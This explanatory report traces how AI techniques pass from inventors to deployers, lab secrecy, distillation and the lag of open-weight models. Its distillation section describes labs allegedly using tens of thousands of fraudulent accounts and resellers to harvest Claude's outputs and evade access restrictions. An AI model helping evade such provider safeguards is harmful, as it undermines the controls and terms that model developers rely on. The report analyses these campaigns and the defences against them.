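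The Stanford group tested DPO on models of up to about six billion parameters. For a few months, DPO had little visible effect on the models people used. In October 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr. Its developers applied DPO to a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, using a new public collection of ranked answers and much smaller updates than usual. The training took a few hours on 16 chips. In November, Ai2 and the University of Washington applied DPO to Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model.

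In December 2023 Mistral used direct preference optimization (DPO) for its Mixtral model. Meta used it, along with other methods, for Llama 3, which it released in April 2024 and put into the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp the same day. For the 405-billion-parameter model that followed in July, Meta chose DPO over the older reinforcement-learning method, which needed more compute and performed worse in Meta's tests. In December 2024 OpenAI began offering DPO to customers who fine-tune its models, but it has not disclosed whether it uses the method itself.

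University and open-source developers could move quickly because somebody else had already paid for pretraining. They could download a capable model, apply DPO overnight and compare the result with the original. They couldn't test an idea for pretraining this way, because they would have to do the pretraining themselves.

### Muon

Muon's inventors first used the optimizer in the GPT-2 speed contest in October 2024 and published a full description in December. Moonshot had tested it on a 16-billion-parameter model and fixed problems with it by February 2025, and released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July. About half of those nine months went to finding out whether Muon worked at a moderate scale, and the rest to the larger model.

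The contest sped up the early stage because anyone could rerun the record on eight rented chips instead of trusting the inventors' comparison with AdamW. Moonshot then needed no permission to use the optimizer, and it was already planning large pretraining runs in which a new optimizer could save a lot of money. Even a company that understands a pretraining idea immediately has to complete a new run to use it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an illustrative figure for that run.

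### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a reasoning model by making the chains of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published an early version of this method, STaR, in March 2022. STaR had a six-billion-parameter model write reasons for its answers, fine-tuned the model on the reasons that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. Repeated fine-tuning is simpler than the reinforcement learning that came later, so the 30 months in the table measure the time from a close precursor to a product.

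OpenAI released o1-preview to paying ChatGPT users in September 2024. It scored far higher on hard mathematics than earlier models. OpenAI published charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full chains of reasoning from users.

DeepSeek showed a reasoning model of its own ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method. It used a technique called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt i receives the score

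Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In DeepSeek's experiment without any worked examples, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

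DeepSeek later put the post-training cost of R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. That figure excludes the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and the experiments behind it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and o1 about ten times as much, but calls the o1 figure speculative. It assumes that o1 started from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

Once DeepSeek published the recipe, small groups could copy parts of it cheaply. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to teach a three-billion-parameter model to solve a number puzzle, for less than $30. In February another Berkeley group spent about $4,500 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher than o1-preview on one mathematics competition. The group started with a small model already trained on R1's answers, and their model had a much narrower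 range of abilities than o1.

Other leading labs may have reproduced the technique sooner than their product launch dates suggest. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced it about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of that time turning a working experiment into a product. OpenAI had probably also finished much of its work some time before the announcement, so the four months between o1-preview and R1 may understate its lead.

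### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. A neural network uses these patterns to predict each atom's position. In November 2020 the system won the CASP14 contest by a very wide margin. Entrants predict protein shapes that scientists have measured but not yet published.

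DeepMind, which Google owns, had described its protein-structure system, AlphaFold 2, only in outline. David Baker's group at the University of Washington knew that it used attention, took related sequences as input, and produced the structure in one network whose output rotates with the protein. They did not know the exact design, the loss functions or the training methods. Baker's group designed its own system, RoseTTAFold, and posted a paper in June 2021, less than seven months after the CASP14 contest.

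RoseTTAFold was not quite as accurate as the original, AlphaFold 2. It averaged 80.3% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a score that measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI read these results off a published chart.

RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. The calculation appears to use the V100's ordinary speed for 16-bit arithmetic. If the training run used the chip's faster matrix units, the same assumptions would give nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, twice the estimate for AlphaFold 2. So it is unclear which system took more compute, but both runs were small compared with those for the large language models of the time.

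The academics also had advantages that are rare in language modelling. Biologists had spent decades building a free public archive of protein structures, and CASP gave every group the same trusted test. Baker's laboratory had worked on the problem for more than 20 years, so it had the expertise to understand and apply new ideas from outside.

DeepMind published its full method and code on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold appeared in *Science*. A week later, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body, opened a database of about 350,000 predicted protein structures. This was the first wide deployment, because biologists could look up a protein without running any software. DeepMind's paper was already under review when the RoseTTAFold preprint came out, so competition can't fully explain the release. Another academic team, OpenFold, later used the published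 method to build a version that was about as accurate as the original and that others could retrain.

### Where the time went

In all six cases, a company was the first to deploy the idea widely, though DeepMind had a public partner. University groups and independent researchers could publish an idea, test it and sometimes reproduce a company's system, but companies supplied the large training runs or the existing products that reached the public. Three of the six deployments used open-weight models, from Stability AI, Meta and Moonshot. The cases therefore fit the claim that companies put ideas to use faster than universities, but they give much less support to the claim that closed companies are faster than open ones.

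The organisation that invented an idea was often not the one that turned it into a product. Stability AI, Meta and Moonshot each built a widely used model from somebody else's published idea, and OpenAI did the same with the Transformer chatbot. Having more resources does not always make a company quicker. Google was slower to release a chatbot because it had a trusted search engine and a profitable advertising business to protect, while a startup with little to lose could release one that sometimes gave false or offensive answers.

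Outsiders moved fastest when they could start with something expensive that already existed. DPO's early users had downloadable language models, Baker's group had the public protein archive, and the Berkeley groups had both a published recipe and pretrained models. Knowing that an approach worked also helped. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. After o1, other labs could spend heavily on reinforcement learning with less fear that it would fail.

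Measuring delay from the first publication or announcement favours companies that keep their work secret. OpenAI could develop o1 in private, then announce and deploy it on the same day, so this method shows no delay. For a university that publishes early, the measured delay begins long before anyone can use the idea. A fair comparison would require the date when each developer first had a working version, which OpenAI has not disclosed for o1.

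### Whose ideas the large models used

An older study, *Who is leading in AI?*, measured more systematically where ideas came from. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced techniques described in a survey of language models to their earliest papers, then checked which ones appeared in the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Google's techniques, not counting DeepMind's, appeared most often. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's.

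So Google was the leading source of techniques in the same period that OpenAI overtook it with a chatbot. By the study's estimate, OpenAI also had the largest known training run, GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The study counts how often developers adopted a technique, not how long they took to adopt it. It also covers only models that their developers had described, and the most advanced companies were already disclosing less.

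The study's method of assigning credit makes the companies' share look larger. It treats layer normalisation as a Google technique, but two of the three inventors were at the University of Toronto, and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both the university and Google. Zhuiyi, a small and little-known Chinese company, also contributed rotary position encoding, which is now common in large language models. The encoding's main inventor, Jianlin Su, later helped adapt Muon at Moonshot.

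### The ideas that nobody used

All six ideas in the table above succeeded, because a technique that never reached a large model has no date of first use to list. Their average delay therefore doesn't show how often ideas fail. Barnett's catalogue has the same limitation because it was drawn from two finished models. Muon's inventors complained that the research literature is full of optimizers that almost nobody adopted, despite claims that they beat AdamW. Major developers have also reported using few of the many published variants of DPO.

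Some ideas that appear to have failed just take years to reach a product. Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, the memory-saving method described earlier, in 2019. An observer in 2020 might reasonably have called it unused, but Google used it in its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model in 2022.

Slow successes also distort comparisons over time, because recent ideas can appear in the table only if they were quick. Brin recalls that in the 1990s a new idea could take decades to become commercially valuable, and he suspects that a shorter wait weakens the case for developing ideas in universities first. The table seems to show the wait getting shorter, since the Transformer took 28 months to reach a wide audience and the three ideas published after STaR (2022) or just before it took between 8 and 11. But the same pattern could appear without any real change. Suppose that in every year half of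 all successful ideas take six months and the other half take 60. In December 2026, the average delay would appear to be 33 months for ideas from 2017 but only six for those from 2024, because the slow ideas from 2024 would not have arrived yet.

A better study would begin with a complete set of papers, such as every paper on pretraining at one conference, and follow each one whether or not anyone used it. It could then use the method medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. If n ideas are unused at the start of a month and developers adopt d of them during it, the estimated chance that an idea stays unused through that month is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these monthly chances together gives the estimated share of ideas still unused after any length of time. An idea that nobody has used counts in n for as long as the study follows it.

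Even that study would miss much of what companies do. A university researcher usually has to publish to build a career, so many unsuccessful academic ideas are on record. A company can drop failed ideas without telling anyone and publish only the ones that worked, which makes its ideas look more reliable than they are. It can also use an academic technique in a closed model without saying so, so the study would wrongly count that technique as unused.

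## How do techniques and abilities pass from the leading labs to others?

A developer can get a technique that a company has kept private by rediscovering it, hiring someone who knows it, or learning from the company's models. How long this takes depends on what the company publishes and what outsiders can learn from its products.

### What the labs keep secret

Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's list. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any, but by 2023 most came without it. The most common way to release a model in 2025 was through an API, which developers used for 45 of the 95. Customers could send requests to these models but could not examine them.

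Outsiders can still estimate some of the details that the labs don't disclose. Epoch AI estimates training compute from a developer's hardware or from the number of arithmetic operations the model's design requires. When it can do neither, it infers compute from benchmark scores. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't show how much of a model's performance came from compute, because they already rely on an assumed relationship between the two.

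Leading labs have withheld some information about their models and research. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, and Anthropic cut material from METR's assessment of its research.

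*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimates how much outsiders miss. Buck would value access to the private information that staff at a leading lab normally see as much as knowing now what a well-informed outsider will know in about 2.5 months.

Buck acknowledges that this figure is a guess. Lab employees Buck asked gave a similar answer, but nobody has done a proper survey. The estimate covers only information that helps to make AI safe, and it applies to a researcher who already hears a lot of industry gossip. A competing developer needs different information, such as details of the training method. Buck ranks algorithms and model designs as the least important kind of inside knowledge because they matter little for safety. A competitor might well need longer than 2.5 months to learn a technique.

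Several secrets lasted longer than that. The project behind o1 existed by November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI also held GPT-4 back for about seven months. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it.

Buck suspects that the labs have fewer such secrets now, because competition pushes them to release models soon after training. A lab with a secure lead would be under less pressure to release quickly. If one company's models began to greatly speed up its research, Buck would expect the company to release less and gossip about it to dwindle.

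### Papers, weights, people and hints

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks whether developers with about a tenth of the leading labs' compute can keep up with them. The answer depends partly on spillovers, which are discoveries that other developers can use without funding the research. A spillover narrows the gap only if developers with less compute gain more from it than the leading labs do. If a published method halves the compute everyone needs, a developer with a tenth of the chips can still do only a tenth as much.

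Papers are free to everyone, and the leading labs read them too. When DeepSeek published GRPO, its reinforcement learning method, OpenAI and Google could use it as well as universities. Papers about pretraining methods, such as Muon, are often more useful to large companies than to universities. Universities still publish most of what they find, while the labs publish less than they used to, so the ideas in papers increasingly flow to the companies with the most chips.

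Open weights reveal more than a paper does. Anyone who downloads them can see the number of layers and how the parts connect, then test the model or continue training it. Moonshot based Kimi K2's design closely on DeepSeek-V3, which saved it a lot of testing. Open-weight developers and closed labs both benefit from these releases, but the closed labs don't share their own weights in return. For example, OpenAI can examine the weights of DeepSeek's latest model, while DeepSeek can only send requests to OpenAI's.

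Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from leading labs to smaller companies, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but higher pay draws people to the leading labs. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Ho guesses that this is one reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Fewer may be going now, since Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

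A departing employee rarely knows everything, because labs restrict information about some projects to the people working on them. Buck thinks a technical employee learns more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

Competitors can also learn from how a model behaves. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models run much faster than the full-sized versions, so Ho thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Competitors also learned from the charts OpenAI published with o1. Buck expects such clues to become rarer as labs sell finished applications, because users often can't tell what the model inside an application is doing.

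Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it, as with AlphaFold 2 and o1. The richest labs can act on that knowledge fastest because they can reassign thousands of chips to the problem.

Research on other industries has found modest spillovers. Ho cites one result in which a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Ho admits that market value is a poor stand-in for training efficiency, but an effect of that size gives little reason to expect copying to replace nine-tenths of a developer's chips. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since Z.ai and MiniMax still spend less than a quarter of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs.

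### How distillation works

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student's developers don't need to know how the teacher works, so a company can keep its methods secret and still lose some of the advantage those methods gave it.

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The training loss at each position is

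−Σ p(v)·ln q(v).

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the student learns from all three numbers at once.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text it produces, so the loss at each position is −ln q(v), where v is the token that appeared. Because the teacher produces each token v with probability p(v), the average of this loss over many answers equals the sum above. The student therefore has the same target, but it needs more text to learn as much because it gets one sampled token at each position instead of the full set of probabilities. Most people in the field call this distillation, although strictly speaking it is only training on another model's outputs.

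DeepSeek published some of the clearest results on training models with another model's outputs when it released R1 in January 2025. After discarding answers that were wrong or hard to read, it had about 800,000 examples, most of them problems with R1's reasoning and answers. It then fine-tuned several open-weight models on them, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A footnote in Ho's essay says these models learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples.

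Very little data was enough. Ho assumes about 5,000 tokens per example, or about 4 billion in total, while Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on nearly 4,000 times as much text. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single machine with eight H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, could do that in less than three days.

The table gives the scores for R1 and the four Qwen student models. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a collection of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

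| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, came fairly close on every test to R1, which has 671 billion in total. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the student's size using reinforcement learning without help from R1. After more than 10,000 training steps, that model scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the student's 72.6%. For a model this small, training on R1's answers took less computing power and produced better results than reinforcement learning.

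Smaller students lost much more on the harder tests. The 7B student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among the four options gets about 25%, R1 scored 46.5 points above that level and the 1.5B student less than nine. The two smallest students may also have done well on MATH partly because DeepSeek built them from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

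The compute saved by distillation depends heavily on the test. Ho calculates that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less for MATH. This difference suggests that part of the gain is specific to mathematics problems.

There is less evidence about broad ability. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 also improved other parts of its recipe, so Ho infers that distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models are also suggestive, since people in blind comparisons preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini version does noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. Ho concludes that distillation can plausibly provide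 a few-fold saving across a wide range of tasks.

### Chinese developers and Claude

A company can distil its own models or any open-weight model whose licence allows it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around these rules. The table's token estimates assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Ho takes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2.

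| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 each | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | coding, tool use |

If the estimates are right, MiniMax collected over 30 times as many tokens as DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek collected much less, but according to Anthropic, it used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In other requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

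Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A lab can therefore begin distilling a new model within a day of its release, long before any competitor could repeat the research behind it.

These findings are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports US limits on selling them chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion that their progress depends on its models. OpenAI made a similar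 complaint to a US congressional committee. Just Security quotes it as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company denied deliberately training on text from OpenAI's models. It added that ordinary web pages contain many answers written by those models, so DeepSeek-V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

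The accusations have grown since February. In April the White House published a memo alleging that Chinese developers were using tens of thousands of accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the alleged campaign from 22 April to 5 June, and CyberScoop reports that it involved 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run newspaper *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

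By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba-affiliated operators between May and July. That is at least 1.6 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the campaign Anthropic described in June. The two periods overlap, so the totals may count some of the same exchanges.

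Some labs may no longer need many Claude accounts of their own. Anthropic says some labs also buy transcripts from companies that resell access to Claude and secretly save their customers' conversations. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude and training on its replies.

The argument over Kimi K3 is harder to judge. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make it. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, implying that 15 days was too short to train a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who called the accusation political, pointed to the lack of evidence, and noted that a model's output has no copyright.

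Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot used Fable 5 in K3's pretraining, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on its answers. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could finish that in under two hours. Collecting and checking the answers would take longer, but probably less than two weeks for a company that already has the software.

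In September 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) repeated the charge in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests in a campaign doesn't measure how much it improved a model.

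The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. Its list of the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but even then GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are too recent for the period they give.

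China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It considers distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

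Together, the accounts make it likely that several Chinese developers collected a great many answers from American models. How much this helped them is unclear. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without those answers, which only the accused companies could do.

Outsiders have looked for signs in a model's writing that it was trained on another model's output. They count the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then arrange the models into a kind of family tree. DeepSeek seems, from this analysis, to have switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training text. Ho is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, partly because people have also suggested that Anthropic learned from DeepSeek.

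ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may have built its models without distilling those of its rivals. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot or MiniMax, so its example is weak evidence of what a poorer developer could manage without distillation.

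### What a student cannot get from its teacher

A student model learns most easily what its training examples cover. A developer that collects millions of answers about programming and mathematics will improve its model's scores on tests of those subjects, but may gain little elsewhere. Factual knowledge is especially hard to fit into a small model. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

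Some of the gains extend beyond public benchmarks. On the day of OpenAI's complaint about Moonshot, Ruberry also reported Anthropic's warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Z.ai is one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation.

Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning. A model that has to complete long tasks with software tools needs to practice recovering from its own mistakes and be rewarded when it does, but a teacher model's transcripts mostly contain the teacher's mistakes. Developers therefore still need training environments, and the software and chips to run them. A good teacher model can make this stage cheaper too. Anthropic says the Chinese labs used Claude to write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and to grade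 answers.

The teacher model's owner can also make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning or offering its best model only to selected customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies watch for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Blocking accounts has worked poorly so far. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, and that a single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. These defences also make the service worse for honest customers, who want to see a model's reasoning and get its best answers.

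### Can efficiency make up for ten times less compute?

Ho concludes that inventing, copying and distilling, even together, probably don't make up for having a tenth of the compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Invention is the only one of the three that could put a poorer developer in the lead. A shortage of chips gives its researchers a strong reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek has found several. DeepSeek can also take more risks, since a failed run costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. But the leading labs can test more ideas, pay more for talented people, and get more out of methods whose gains grow with scale. Ho points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, and expects the richer labs to innovate at least as fast.

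That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because invention often needs little computing. Inventing the Transformer, for example, took little. Ho also thinks inventions that bring a tenfold gain are rare, but Magic, a small company, has since found a roughly fiftyfold saving in pretraining. Whether Magic keeps its advantage depends on how soon the leading labs find the same improvements, if they haven't already.

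Copying helps both sides, and the leader keeps improving while the follower completes a new training run. Distillation favours the follower much more clearly, because the company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it.

Open-weight models have nevertheless stayed within months of the leading closed ones. To compare this with Ho's argument, one has to convert a gap in compute into a lag in time. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let m be the follower's advantage in efficiency from every source, including distillation. Let G be the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute, which is its actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If the follower now performs as the leader did L years ago, then

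G^L = R ÷ m, and so L = ln(R ÷ m) ÷ ln G.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so G is 5 if methods don't improve. If methods also improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, G is 20.

| Compute ratio R | Efficiency advantage m | Lag if G = 5 | Lag if G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (none) | 17 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 4 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 50 | 4 | 19 months | 10 months |

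If "several times" means an m of 4, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about four to seven months behind. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 is three to six months behind in reasoning, which is roughly what Ho's argument predicts. The lag would also stay about the same from year to year if R, m and G did. Ho guesses that the lag has held steady because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much.

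The third row is harder to reconcile with Ho's view. DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain V4, while Grok 4 took 50 times as much. At that ratio, a lag of three to six months would require an 11- to 33-fold efficiency advantage, well above anything Ho attributes to distillation. Ho suspects that xAI used its compute inefficiently on Grok 4, in which case 50 is too high a ratio for a typical leading model. Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of models that learned from a teacher's answers, so that the true lag is longer than the measured one. Buck similarly argues that because open-weight developers probably distilled a good deal, their models' scores understate how far behind they are in algorithms. The remaining possibility is that the followers' methods are better than Ho thinks.

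The compute gap may widen or narrow. American companies are building data centres that will hold millions of chips, and US export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese companies could narrow the compute gap by renting chips abroad, smuggling them, or buying better ones made at home, though Ho doubts that domestic chips will help much within two or three years. By the formula, each doubling of R adds three to five months to the lag. If the leading labs stopped distillation altogether, and if distillation accounts for the whole fourfold advantage, the lag for a developer with a tenth of their compute would grow from between four and seven months to between nine and 17.

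## How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same performance. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. They differ partly because open-weight models are further behind at some tasks than at others, and partly because researchers measure the lag differently.

### How to compute a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The calculation starts from the day an open-weight model's weights became public, and looks back to the first day that a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. Let s be the best open-weight score on day t. The lag on that day is

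L(t) = t − T(s),

where T(s) is the first day on which a closed model scored at least s.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so T(s) was still 1 September and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag will grow by one day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, which will raise s and move T(s) to a later date.

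The measured lag therefore depends heavily on the day it is measured. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every 90 days and is 60 days behind at release. The lag then grows from 60 days to 150 before the next release, so measuring only at release would give 60 days, when the average over all days is 105.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on this index, scored 323. Fable 5 reached that level 175 days before Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, so Ergo was 177 days behind by 3 December. The starting date can be uncertain too. Raschka's count implies that Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but Moonshot's Randy Xian said it became public on 1 July. Counting from 1 July would cut Ergo's lag at release from 175 days to 153.

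The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Measured to the unveiling, the lag was 52 days. The unveiling date is better for judging how far behind Moonshot's researchers are, while the date the weights were published is better for judging when other people could run the model themselves.

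All these figures compare an open-weight model with the best closed model from any company. Franzen notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. So an open-weight model can be months behind the best closed model and still ahead of a recent model from a leading lab.

### What the measurements found

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it measured how many months after the best closed models the best open-weight models reached the same scores. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

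A comparison from around May 2026 measures the lag separately on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It sets score thresholds roughly five percentage points apart and measures the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. Across about 110 such crossings, the recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

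Mozilla used METR's measurements of task length. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By Mozilla's fit, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can, and the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the time that closed models needed to grow by that ratio:

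5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

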